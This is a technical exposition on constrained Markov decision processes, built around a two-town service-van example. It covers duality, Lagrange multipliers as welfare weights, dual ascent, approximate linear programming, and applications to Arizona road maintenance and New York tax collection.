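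Bellman's principle fails for the same reason. It says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan reaches, and backward induction relies on it. The plan "stay one day, move on the second, then serve South" is optimal on the first morning. On the second morning the van is in North again, so an operator who solves the same problem afresh gets the same answer, which is to stay today and leave tomorrow. The van never leaves, and South gets nothing. If the operator re-solves using only stationary policies, the van stays in North with probability 2/3 and in South with probability 2/5, and South gets 2/29, or about 0.07, which is still less than it was promised.

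The operator has forgotten that the debt to South grows. South was due 1/4 on the first morning and got nothing that day. The remaining days carry half the weight, so from the second morning on South is due 1/2. That is the most the van can deliver from North, so the van has to leave at once. A planner who records the outstanding debt as part of the state can use Bellman's principle again, but this enlarges the state space. The state space also grows when the agent cannot see the state, as a later section explains.

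### Demands that cannot all be met

Stakeholders may ask for more than any policy can deliver. Suppose North demands 1/2 and South demands 1/3. The linear program then has no solution, and a solver can return a short proof of this, consisting of a weight for each stakeholder and a bound on the weighted total. With weights 1 and 2, the demands add up to 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, but V_N + 2V_S is at most 1 for every policy, as the previous section showed. The dual values v(North) = 2 and v(South) = 4 certify this bound, because they satisfy the dual inequalities when the two rewards are combined with the same weights.

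Such weights exist whenever the demands conflict. The attainable set is closed, bounded and convex, so a straight line (or, with more stakeholders, a plane) can then separate it from the demands. The proof covers every policy, including those that depend on the full history.

The proof does not determine whose demand should be reduced. One option is to lower every demand by the same amount t and minimize t, which is another linear program. Here the minimum t is 1/18, and the towns get 4/9 and 5/18. Equal cuts are a choice about fairness, and a proportional cut would give a different answer.

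### Insisting on a deterministic policy

An operator may dislike randomization because it is harder to explain to the residents of South and can lead to different decisions on two identical days. But if the van must follow a stationary deterministic policy, the only possible values are (1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (0, 0). Only (0, 1/2) keeps the promise, so North's value falls from 1/2 to 0.

Finding the best stationary deterministic policy under constraints is also computationally hard. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to the start. The n nodes become states, and the roads out of each node become actions, so a stationary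 deterministic policy picks one road per node. If the policy first returns to the start after k steps, it spends a discounted share (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^k) of its time there. If it never returns, the share is 1 − γ. Because the share differs for every k, two linear inequalities that force it to equal (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^n) leave only the deterministic policies that trace a Hamiltonian cycle. Randomized policies can have the same share without tracing such a cycle, which is why the linear program stays easy to solve.

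A deterministic plan that depends on the day can sometimes replace randomization. "Stay one day, then move and serve South" reaches (1/2, 1/4) exactly, but only because 1/4 happens to fit the discount factor. If South is promised 1/3 instead, the best such plan is to leave at once, serve South for two days, drive back on the fourth and remain in North. This gives values of (1/16, 3/8), compared with (1/3, 1/3) for the randomized optimum. The gap shrinks as γ approaches 1, because each day carries less weight. With γ = 0.99, staying in North for 108 days and then leaving gives North a value within about 0.001 of the optimum.

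A single random choice can close the gap completely. For the promise of 1/3 at γ = 1/2, the van leaves on the first morning with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second, with no randomization after that. Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) proved in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* that an optimal policy of this kind exists even when rewards have different discount factors. The policy randomizes only before some fixed step, and doing so adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves an algorithm for finding policies that eventually become stationary and deterministic.

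For problems with a fixed horizon, Jeremy McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) avoids the hardness by approximation. Its algorithm finds a deterministic policy as close to the best one as the user likes, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the required precision. The algorithm rounds the value still to be earned and adds it to the state, much like South's debt above. This does not contradict Feinberg's result, which concerns exact answers and policies that cannot change with the date.

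### Keeping promises while learning

All of this assumes that the operator knows the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them cannot tell in advance whether a policy meets the demands. Efroni and colleagues let the agent violate the demands during learning and bound the total shortfall in two ways. The stricter measure adds up the shortfalls and ignores any surplus. The looser one lets a surplus in one episode cancel a shortfall in another, so a town that gets nothing in half of the episodes and twice its due in the rest counts as having no shortfall. They proved bounds on the stricter measure for algorithms that solve a linear program over occupancy measures in each episode. For algorithms that adjust Lagrange multipliers as they go, which need less computation, they bounded only the looser measure and left open whether the stricter one can be bounded too.

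### Road maintenance in Arizona

The best-known early application is to roads. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, describe a system that chose maintenance policies for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. The states are pavement conditions, the actions are repairs, and traffic and weather wear the pavement down at random. According to *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), a linear program minimized the cost of keeping the whole network at specified standards. These standards are the constraints that protect drivers, while the objective limits spending. Crews can carry out a randomized policy because x(s,a) can stand for the share of miles in condition s that get repair a. If the solution splits a condition between two repairs, crews can treat some of those miles one way and the rest the other.

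*A Statewide Pavement Management System* reports a saving of $14 million in the first year, fiscal 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. The often-quoted further saving of $101 million over the next four years was a forecast. Both numbers come from people with a stake in the project. Kulkarni worked for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, which shared a management science award for the system with the state's transportation department, and Way worked for the department. The savings are also hard to check from outside because they are measured against a repair programme that nobody carried out. The Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) confirms that the department used the system. The models were largely complete by 1979, and the optimization model was first applied in 1980.

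Arizona has since replaced its early system, which the Arizona Department of Transportation (2020) describes as hard-coded mainframe software that needed code changes to maintain. The department bought commercial software in 2006 and awarded a contract for a replacement in 2016. The new system predicts wear with deterministic curves and uses decision trees to recommend treatments. Alaska also adopted a Markov decision model for its roads, with committees of managers setting the target conditions and budgets. Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni reported a projected saving of $3.9 million a year, compared with an average budget of $28 million over the previous ten years.

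### Tax collection in New York

New York State's system for collecting overdue taxes has better-documented results. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes a constrained MDP whose states summarize a debtor's history in about 200 features. The actions include letters, phone calls, field visits, warrants (liens on the debtor's assets) and levies (orders to a bank or other third party to hand over money), and the reward is the money collected. The constraints come from the staff hours available in each office, caps on the number of certain actions and about 300 legal and business rules, one of which forbids a levy unless the state already has a warrant. The system has to look ahead partly because of that rule, since a warrant may bring in no money right away but makes a levy possible later.

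The system estimates the long-run return of each action from past cases instead of solving the occupancy program, because the team considered it unrealistic to estimate the transition probabilities reliably with so many features. At each round of estimation, a linear program allocates actions across all debtors within the limits, which replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a constrained one. Since Bellman's principle can fail under constraints, the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, and Miller and colleagues claim only that it is near-optimal.

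The system went live in December 2009. Collections in 2010 were $83 million higher than in 2009, a rise of 8.2%. Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40–50 million of this, because collections normally grew by 2–4% a year. That growth on roughly $1 billion is $20–40 million, which would leave $43–63 million, so their estimate is cautious given their own growth figures. They multiply it by three to project $120–150 million over three years. Their original target was $90 million according to the abstract and $99 million according to the text.

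The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Collections had risen 6% in 2009, helped by a new program that matched bank accounts to debtors. If they had risen another 6% in 2010 without the system, it would account for only about $22 million. The agency expected a rise of 3%, nearly all of it from the new system, because the novelty of the bank matching was wearing off and the call center was short of staff. On that forecast, almost all of the $83 million would come from the system. The agency and IBM, which built the system together, did the evaluation themselves, and there was no control group.

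The figures for individual actions are stronger evidence. The agency issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%. These figures imply that total revenue rose by about 11% from warrants and 8% from levies. Dropping the least promising cases would not explain this increase, because it would raise revenue per action but not total revenue. Miller and colleagues conclude that all parties benefited, although they measured the effect on debtors only by the number of actions taken against them. The rules and caps protected debtors, but no constraint guaranteed them any particular value.

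## Lagrange multipliers as implicit welfare weights (from the 1980s)

The Lagrange multiplier of South's promise, the 2 in 1 − 2b, is the rate at which North's best value falls as the promise grows. It is also a welfare weight, because an operator who keeps the promise with the least loss to North acts as if South's value counted twice as much as North's. Constraints can be converted into weights this way in any constrained MDP. The weights determine the best attainable value exactly, but often not the policy that attains it.

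### Replacing a promise with a weight

Let V_0 be the expected total that the operator maximizes, and let each stakeholder i demand a value of at least b_i. The Lagrangian replaces these hard limits with a charge for falling short and a credit for exceeding them, both at a rate λ_i ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = V_0 + Σ_i λ_i (V_i − b_i)

For fixed rates, the terms λ_i b_i are constants, and the remaining terms add up to the expected total of a single reward, r_0 + Σ_i λ_i r_i. The best policy for those rates therefore solves an ordinary MDP in which λ_i is the weight on stakeholder i's value. In the van example, a day of service in North has reward 1 and a day in South has reward λ.

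Let d(λ) be the highest value the Lagrangian can reach for a given λ. No policy that meets the demands can have a V_0 above d(λ), since such a policy only collects credits, which makes its Lagrangian at least as large as its V_0. Every choice of weights thus gives an upper bound, and the dual problem looks for the lowest one. With a promise of 1/4 to South, the van's best response is to stay in North if λ is below 2 and to go South at once if λ is above 2, so

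d(λ) = max(1 − λ/4, λ/4).

The first term falls with λ, the second rises, and they cross at λ = 2, where both equal 1/2. The value 1/2 is also North's best value under the promise.

Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best value, so the duality gap between them is zero. In a finite MDP, this follows from linear programming whenever some policy meets the demands. This result depends on allowing randomized policies. With only stationary deterministic policies, the lowest bound would still be 1/2, but North's best value would be 0.

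Complementary slackness means that λ_i (V_i − b_i) = 0 at the optimum, so a stakeholder's demand has zero weight unless it is met exactly. Suppose the operator also promises that the van will drive at most 3/10 of the time. The best policy drives only 1/4 of the time, so this second promise has zero weight.

Slater's condition, introduced in the previous section, keeps the weights from growing too large. If a policy exceeds every demand by at least φ and has an objective value of V_0, its Lagrangian is at least V_0 + φ Σ λ_i. At the optimal weights this cannot exceed the best value V*, so

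Σ λ_i ≤ (V* − V_0) / φ.

Going South immediately exceeds South's promise by 1/4 and gives North nothing, so λ is at most (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and here it equals 2. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a similar bound of 2/φ. If South is promised 1/2, Slater's condition fails and every λ ≥ 2 solves the dual problem.

### The right weights can leave the policy open

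With λ = 2 the van's combined objective is V_N + 2V_S = 1 − 3x(South, move), so every policy that never leaves South is optimal. That includes the policy the operator wants, which stays in North with probability 2/3 each day, but also staying in North for good, which breaks the promise, and going South at once, which gives North nothing. A standard solver returns a deterministic policy, so it would pick one of the last two. Changing the weight slightly doesn't help, since at 1.99 the only best choice is to stay in North, and at 2.01 it is to leave at once.

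*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties are common. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so if a constrained problem can only be solved by randomizing, the weighted MDP has at least one optimal policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

Their own example is more extreme than the van example. An agent moves among three regions and must maximize its time in region 0 while spending at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2. From region 0 it has to move to 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to 0. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem. If the weights on regions 1 and 2 are both below 1, maximizing the weighted reward means spending half the time in region 0. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it means staying in that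 weight's region forever. The correct weights are both 1, but then every region gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, so the weights give no information about what to do.

With a single constraint, a policy is easy to recover. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, maximized a long-run average reward under a limit on average cost, in models with finitely many states, one of which the process can always reach. They subtracted λ times the cost from the reward and studied the best policy as λ rises. Neither its reward nor its cost increases, so there is a critical λ at which the cost drops to the limit or jumps past it. If it jumps, two deterministic policies are optimal at the critical λ, one with cost above the limit and one with cost below. Choosing between them at every step with a biased coin is also optimal for the weighted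 reward, whatever the bias. The cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias meets the limit exactly. For the van, the two policies are "always stay" and "go South and stay", and choosing the first with probability 2/3 meets the limit.

The critical λ can be infinite if no policy keeps the cost strictly below its limit and the number of actions is infinite. Consider a model with one state in which the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, receives reward √a and incurs cost a, and suppose the limit on the cost is zero. For any λ of at least 1/2, √a − λa is largest at a = 1/(4λ²), which is above zero, so no finite λ enforces the limit.

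Another way to remove the ties is to change the objective slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a strictly convex penalty, such as one that makes the policy spread its probability over several actions. The optimum is then unique, and they prove that the constrained and weighted problems have the same solution. However, the resulting policy is optimal for the penalized objective, which only approximates the original one.

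### What a negotiator can learn from the weights

A multiplier measures how much the objective falls per unit increase in a demand. For example, if the multiplier on South's promise is 2, North would lose 0.02 if that promise were raised by 0.01. When there are several demands, the one with the largest multiplier lowers the objective most per unit increase. A linear-programming solver computes the multipliers along with the solution.

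The weights need not reflect a judgement of how much each stakeholder matters. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities, in which each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income. An extra unit of money adds little to a rich consumer's utility, so rich consumers tend to have large weights. These weights reflect what each consumer owned to begin with, not a choice about fairness, just as the van's weights reflect what each town managed to demand.

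The proof also resembles the computation of multipliers. For any set of weights, Negishi takes the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities and uses its Lagrange multipliers as prices of goods. At those prices, some consumers spend more than their income and others less, and he adjusts the weights according to the differences. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment, and the corresponding allocation is an equilibrium.

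The van's weight of 2 is a misleading measure of South's importance. It depends on units, so if South counted service in hours, with eight to a day, the multiplier would be 1/4. It also depends on geography and discounting, because it reflects a one-day wait for the van. For a general discount factor γ the multiplier is 1/γ, which is 2 when γ = 1/2 and about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. Finally, the multiplier is the same for every promise between 0 and 1/2. Promises of 0.1 and 0.4 lead to the very different outcomes (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), but the implied objective is V_N + 2V_S in both cases.

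The multipliers are also valid only locally. With South promised 1/4 and driving limited to 3/10, the multiplier is 2 on South's demand and 0 on the driving limit. The 0 means only that the driving limit doesn't lower the optimal value at the current promise. On the best policies the van drives exactly as much as it serves South, so South can never get more than 3/10. If a negotiator relied on these multipliers and raised South's promise to 1/3, no policy would satisfy both the promise and the driving limit.

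Sometimes the multiplier λ isn't unique. If a fair coin picks the van's starting town, the corners of the attainable set are (3/4, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 3/4) and (0, 0). Each unit promised to South lowers North's value by 1/2 up to a promise of 1/2, and by 2 above that. If the promise is exactly 1/2, every λ between 1/2 and 2 solves the dual problem. The lower end of this range is North's gain per unit if the promise is reduced, and the upper end is its loss per unit if the promise is raised. Any λ strictly inside the range, used as South's welfare weight, singles out the right policy, which is to stay put in both towns. So in a finite model with one demand, the weight is unique exactly when it doesn't single out one outcome.

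If the demands are infeasible, the weights have no upper limit. With a promise of 0.6 to South, the bound d(λ) is max(1 − 0.6λ, −0.1λ), which falls to −∞ as λ grows. An algorithm that keeps raising the weight until South is satisfied will never stop, so a very large weight is a reason to check whether the demand can be met.

For all these reasons a weight is a poor substitute for the demand it came from. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the combined reward need not carry over to new transition probabilities or new constraints, and even a new starting point can be enough to break it. Suppose the van starts in South. Under the original promise of 1/4 to South, North can get 3/8. Under the objective V_N + 2V_S, the van never leaves South and North gets nothing. (Nash welfare, which a later section covers, also implies weights, but they change with the outcome.)

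### Finding the weights by trial and error

Many models are too large for a linear program or have unknown transition probabilities, and the usual method then is to adjust the weights step by step. It is known as dual ascent, or as dual descent when the original problem is a maximization. It starts with some weights, typically all zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP with reward r_0 + Σ_i λ_i r_i.
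2. Evaluate or estimate the value V_i that the resulting policy gives to each stakeholder.
3. Replace each λ_i with max(0, λ_i + η(b_i − V_i)), where η is a step size.

The update thus raises a stakeholder's weight when they get less than promised and lowers it when they get more. Language model developers use the same update to balance helpfulness against safety, as a later section describes.

With a promise of 1/4 and η = 1.2, the van stays in North for the first seven rounds, and each round adds 0.3 to South's weight. In the eighth round the weight is 2.1, so the van goes South at once. South then gets 1/2, more than the promised 1/4, and its weight drops to 1.8. From then on the weight alternates between 1.8 and 2.1, and the policy alternates between staying in North and going South at once. A smaller step size keeps the weight closer to 2 but does not stop the alternation, because the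 van's best response switches abruptly between these two policies at 2.

The average values do converge to (1/2, 1/4) as the early rounds count for less. After 100 rounds, they are 0.53 for North and 0.235 for South. They converge because the weight tracks South's accumulated shortfall. If λ starts at zero, South's average shortfall over K rounds is at most λ/(ηK), where λ is the final weight, and this goes to zero as K grows because the weight stays bounded. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated deficit. For long-run average rewards, they proved that the demands are met with probability one and that the objective falls short of the best value by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far any single reward can be from its target.

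The operator can turn the average into a policy by picking one round at random, once, and following its policy from then on, or by averaging the occupancy measures and dividing each state-action entry by the total for its state. Averaging the action probabilities fails for the same reason as in the first section. When the policies are neural networks, even the correct average is awkward because it requires storing every network in the sequence.

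Primal-dual methods save computation by replacing the first step with a single small improvement of the current policy, but this makes the policy lag behind the weights. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on the three-region problem, the weight on region 1 passed its threshold of 1 after about 382,000 runs of the agent, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. In the meantime the weight kept growing, and the agent kept neglecting region 1. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object to relying on averages for safety constraints, because surpluses can hide serious violations.

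One repair is to accept the alternation and keep updating the weights after training, while the agent acts. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this with a single policy that takes the current weights as part of its state and is trained to respond optimally to any weights. The planner in the previous section did something similar by recording South's outstanding debt. In a test with four regions that needed at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, though, so a region may still go unvisited for long stretches.

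The repair that Müller and colleagues propose is an augmented Lagrangian, in which the charge for a shortfall grows with its size. For the van, the first step of each round becomes maximizing

V_N − (1/(2η)) · max(0, λ + η(1/4 − V_S))².

With λ = 0 and η = 16, the best point in the triangle of attainable values is (3/4, 1/8). South is 1/8 short, so its weight rises to 16 · 1/8 = 2. In the second round, the best point is (1/2, 1/4), and the algorithm stays there. The quadratic term penalizes both extremes, so the mixture is the unique optimum and the alternation stops.

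The drawback is that the first step is no longer an ordinary MDP. It is still a convex problem over occupancy measures, and Müller and colleagues solve it approximately through a series of ordinary MDPs. They proved that over K episodes of learning, both the total loss in the objective and the total shortfall grow roughly like √K, even on the stricter measure that ignores surpluses. This only partly answers the question Efroni and colleagues had left open, because the agent must know from the start a policy that meets every demand with room to spare, and a lower bound on that room. Stooke and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed a repair based on control engineering, and Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) one based on optimistic gradient methods. According to Müller and colleagues, both worked well in experiments but had no guarantees for learning in an unknown model.

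### How far strong duality extends

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for models with continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. The result is not obvious because the problem is not convex in the policy. They show that the best objective value is a concave function of the demands. Given two sets of demands and a best policy for each, averaging the policies' occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, which meets the average demands and achieves the average objective value. The best policy for the average demands does at least as well, which proves concavity. Together with Slater's condition, this implies a zero duality gap.

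Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, so in practice the gap is no longer zero. Paternain and colleagues bounded the loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state. The bound grows with the size of the Lagrange multipliers, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that the networks people typically use, which output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action, may not be flexible enough to make the bound small.

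In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished with an exact solver for the first step of dual descent. It shrank more slowly with a single gradient step per round, and it grew when the agent had to treat neighbouring positions alike.

Paternain and colleagues concluded that solving the dual also solves the constrained problem, and that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers published the three-region problem, which shows that this conclusion holds for the optimal value but not necessarily for the policy.

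The duality gap can be positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Robust* versions of the problem evaluate each stakeholder's value under the transition probabilities that are worst for that stakeholder, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines all the values, and the averaging argument no longer applies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive but becomes zero when the uncertainty is removed.

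Strong duality can hold with risk-averse constraints under stronger assumptions. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, consider constraints on, for instance, the average of the worst tenth of rewards instead of the average of all rewards. They introduce an auxiliary number t for each constraint and one for the objective. For fixed values of t, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP with modified rewards and has a zero duality gap under Slater's condition. The search over t stays outside the Lagrangian, and the method is exact if Slater's condition holds throughout a range of values of t around the best ones.

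This notion of risk applies to the rewards of individual steps, weighted by the occupancy measure x, rather than to a stakeholder's total reward. It therefore gives the same score to every policy with the same x, and cannot rule out the policy that tosses a coin once and then abandons one of the towns for good.

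## Models too large to write out (from the 1980s)

The linear programs so far have one variable for each state and action, which is cheap for two towns. But suppose a repair crew looks after m sites, each of which is good, worn or broken, and every day the crew either repairs one site or rests. A state has to record the condition of every site, so there are 3^m states with m + 1 actions in each:

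| Sites | States | Variables in the exact program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 1,458 |
| 12 | 531,441 | about 6.9 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 73 billion |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10^19 | about 5 × 10^20 |

With 40 sites, storing one number per state would take about 97 million terabytes. Operations researchers call this growth in the number of states the curse of dimensionality. New York's tax system had the same problem, with 200 features per debtor.

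Some large problems escape it. Arizona needed only one set of variables for all its roads, because its standards limited averages over the network and one mile's wear did not affect another's. The crew's sites compete for the same crew every day, so the operator cannot plan for each one separately. (A later section covers another escape, which is available when stakeholders are interchangeable.)

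### How large a program solvers can handle

Kalagarla and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find an exact solution to the two-agent problem from the section on constraints, in which the agents must reach their goals on a grid and avoid obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid the program had 512,000 variables and took 111 seconds to build and solve. On an 8 × 8 grid it had 10.24 million variables and took nine and a half hours.

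The time therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of variables. At that rate, a 16 × 16 grid, with about 229 million variables, would take about five months. When each agent planned separately, the 8 × 8 program shrank to about 23,000 variables and took 57 seconds, and the resulting policies earned 98.6% of the exact optimum. These timings are only a rough guide because they come from one solver and one kind of problem in 2024.

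Standard solvers spend most of their time on large systems of linear equations. First-order methods avoid those systems by making many small updates to x and v. Each update only requires multiplying the transition probabilities by a vector, which graphics processors do quickly. The answers are less accurate, but this matters little here because an approximate dual solution still yields a rigorous upper bound after the small correction described earlier.

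Memory is still a limit, and the transition probabilities can take up more of it than the variables. If each of 20 good sites may become worn overnight, a single day of rest has 2^20 (about a million) possible outcomes.

### Approximating the dual

The dual program has one unknown v(s) per state. Approximate linear programming, which Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in *Generalized polynomial approximations in Markovian decision processes* (1985), searches only among combinations of a few chosen basis functions φ_k:

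v(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + … + w_K φ_K(s)

The unknowns are now the K weights. For the crew, the basis functions could be a constant and two functions for each site, one that equals 1 when the site is worn and one that equals 1 when it is broken. Forty sites then need 81 weights.

Every v the program can return still satisfies the dual inequalities, so the upper bound it gives is valid but may be loose. When a day of service in South earns 3, the best bound from a constant basis function is the earlier bound of 3, while a single basis function that equals 1 in North and 2 in South gives the exact bound of 3/2.

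How loose the bound can be depends on how well the basis functions fit. Suppose some combination of them is within δ of the optimal values v* in every state, and the constant function is one of them. This combination may violate the dual inequalities, but by at most (1 + γ)δ, since the left side is off by at most δ and the right side by at most γδ. Adding (1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ) in every state repairs all the violations. The repaired v exceeds v* by at most

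δ + (1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ) = 2δ/(1 − γ),

and after scaling by 1 − γ, its upper bound exceeds the best value by at most 2δ. The program finds the lowest available bound, so it does at least as well.

The weak point of this argument is that δ is the worst error over all states, including those the system almost never reaches. A sharper result by de Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, allows larger errors in extreme states. It measures errors relative to a Lyapunov function, a positive function whose discounted expected value falls at every step whatever the action. The bound has three factors:

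- how closely the basis functions can match v*, relative to the Lyapunov function
- how strongly the system drifts towards states where the Lyapunov function is small
- the average of the Lyapunov function under the weights that the program's objective gives to the states

For jobs that pass through a line of queues, all three stay bounded however many queues there are, under some assumptions about stability.

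*Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, a shorter account of the same work by de Farias and Van Roy, reports an experiment with eight queues. The program had 47 variables, used polynomials of degree two as basis functions, and took its constraints from 5,000 sampled states. In simulation, the resulting policy left more than 10% fewer jobs waiting than the best of three simple rules, one of which was to serve the longest queue first. The researchers chose the best of three settings for the weights in the objective, so the comparison slightly favours their method.

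### Too many constraints

The approximate program has few unknowns but still one inequality for each state and action. One remedy is to impose only a random sample of the inequalities. How many are enough is the subject of a second paper by de Farias and Van Roy (2004), *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*. With probability at least 1 − η, a sample of

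(4/ε) · (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/η))

inequalities is enough to ensure that any weights satisfying the sample violate at most a share ε of all the inequalities. The total number of inequalities does not appear in the formula. For the crew's 81 weights, with ε and η both at 1%, the sample has about 232,000 inequalities out of 5 × 10^20.

The share ε is measured under the sampling distribution. Even a small ε can matter a great deal, because dropping a single constraint from a general linear program can move the optimum arbitrarily far. de Farias and Van Roy prove that approximate linear programs are less sensitive to dropped constraints, but only if the sampling distribution reflects the states that an optimal policy visits. They call this requirement a major weakness, because the program is supposed to find the optimal policy. Sampling also gives up the guaranteed upper bound, since the solution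 may violate inequalities outside the sample.

The crew's problem doesn't need sampling. If rewards add up over sites and each site wears independently, the slack in every inequality is a constant plus one term per site that depends only on that site's condition. The smallest slack over all 3^40 states is therefore the constant plus each site's smallest term. Checking one action takes 120 small calculations, and checking all 41 takes fewer than 5,000, so the crew's operator can get a proven upper bound from a program small enough for a laptop. The bound may still be loose, because values that add up over sites cannot account for two breakdowns in the same week being worse than two breakdowns a year apart.

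Other repairs deliberately loosen the inequalities. A single state with unusual rewards can force v up everywhere, as South's reward of 3 did with the constant basis function. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, observe that the original program considers only approximations on one side of the true values, and they question that restriction. Their smoothed version allows some violation, up to a limit. *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (2020) starts from another approach, which adds up groups of inequalities with positive weights and imposes only the sums. Both approaches make the program easier to satisfy but lose the guaranteed bound.

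### Promises in the approximate program

Each promise b_i to a stakeholder adds only one unknown to the approximate dual, its Lagrange multiplier λ_i. The reward in the inequalities becomes r_0 + Σ_i λ_i r_i, and the program subtracts Σ_i λ_i b_i from the bound. It can also be used to prove that promises conflict, in the same way as the exact program, however many states there are.

Finding a policy that achieves the promised values is harder. The usual choice is the greedy policy, which takes the action that looks best given v. It is deterministic, so it has the same problem as a solver's solution to the weighted problem in the previous section. Even for a single reward, the greedy policy's loss depends on the errors in v at the states it visits. The objective should therefore give those states the most weight, but they aren't known until the program is solved.

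### Approximating the occupancy measure

The alternative is to approximate x, which gives randomized policies directly. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2014) do this for long-run average costs in *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*. They write x as a combination of d feature vectors, leaving only d unknowns. Few such combinations, or none, satisfy the flow constraints exactly, so the method penalizes negative entries and flow violations. To avoid summing the penalty over all states, each step samples one state and one state-action pair and uses them to adjust the unknowns. Finally, the method sets negative entries to zero and recovers a policy by the usual division.

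The x that the program reports is then no longer the occupancy measure of the recovered policy. Suppose South has been promised 1/4, and an approximate program for the van returns this:

| | x(North, stay) | x(North, move) | x(South, stay) | x(South, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the program | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Recovered policy in practice | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The reported x appears to more than keep the promise, since it gives South 0.3. But it violates the flow constraints, with 0.1 too little time in North and 0.1 too much in South. The policy recovered from x stays in North with probability 6/7 each day and gives South only 1/8, half of what the operator promised.

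The differences between the reported and actual time in each state add up to at most the total flow violation divided by 1 − γ, because they satisfy the same equation as in the earlier uniqueness proof, with the violation added on the right. Here the bound is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the two rows of the table differ by 0.35 in total. For average costs, the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering plays the role of 1/(1 − γ).

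With a tolerance ε, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. The recovered policy's actual cost exceeds that of any other candidate by at most the candidate's total violation divided by ε, plus a term proportional to ε. The number of states does not appear in these bounds, but making ε ten times smaller takes about ten thousand times as many steps. The proof also assumes that the system forgets its starting state quickly under every policy, which fails for a van that always stays where it is. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in a later version for discounted costs, in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*. They point out that earlier guarantees meant little unless the basis functions could match the optimal values closely, whereas theirs compares the result with the best policy the features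 can express, however good or bad that policy is.

Policies the operator already has are a good source of features. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) combines the occupancy measures of a few base policies, which simulation can estimate if the model is very large. The paper proves that the resulting policy is near-optimal when the base policies spend their time in much the same states and actions. Any combination whose weights add up to 1 satisfies the flow constraints exactly, so it can fail to be an occupancy measure only if it has negative entries.

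If the weights are also non-negative, the only approximation is the choice of base policies. An operator with 20 policies can estimate each one's value vector by simulation, then solve a linear program with 20 unknowns and one constraint per promise. To carry out the solution, the operator picks one base policy at random on the first day, using the weights as probabilities. For the van, mixing "always stay" and "go South and stay" is enough to reach every point on the triangle's slanted edge.

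Simulation can easily check whether a policy found by any method delivers its promised values, even in a model so large that optimizing it is hard. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a stakeholder's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the model has four states or 10^19.

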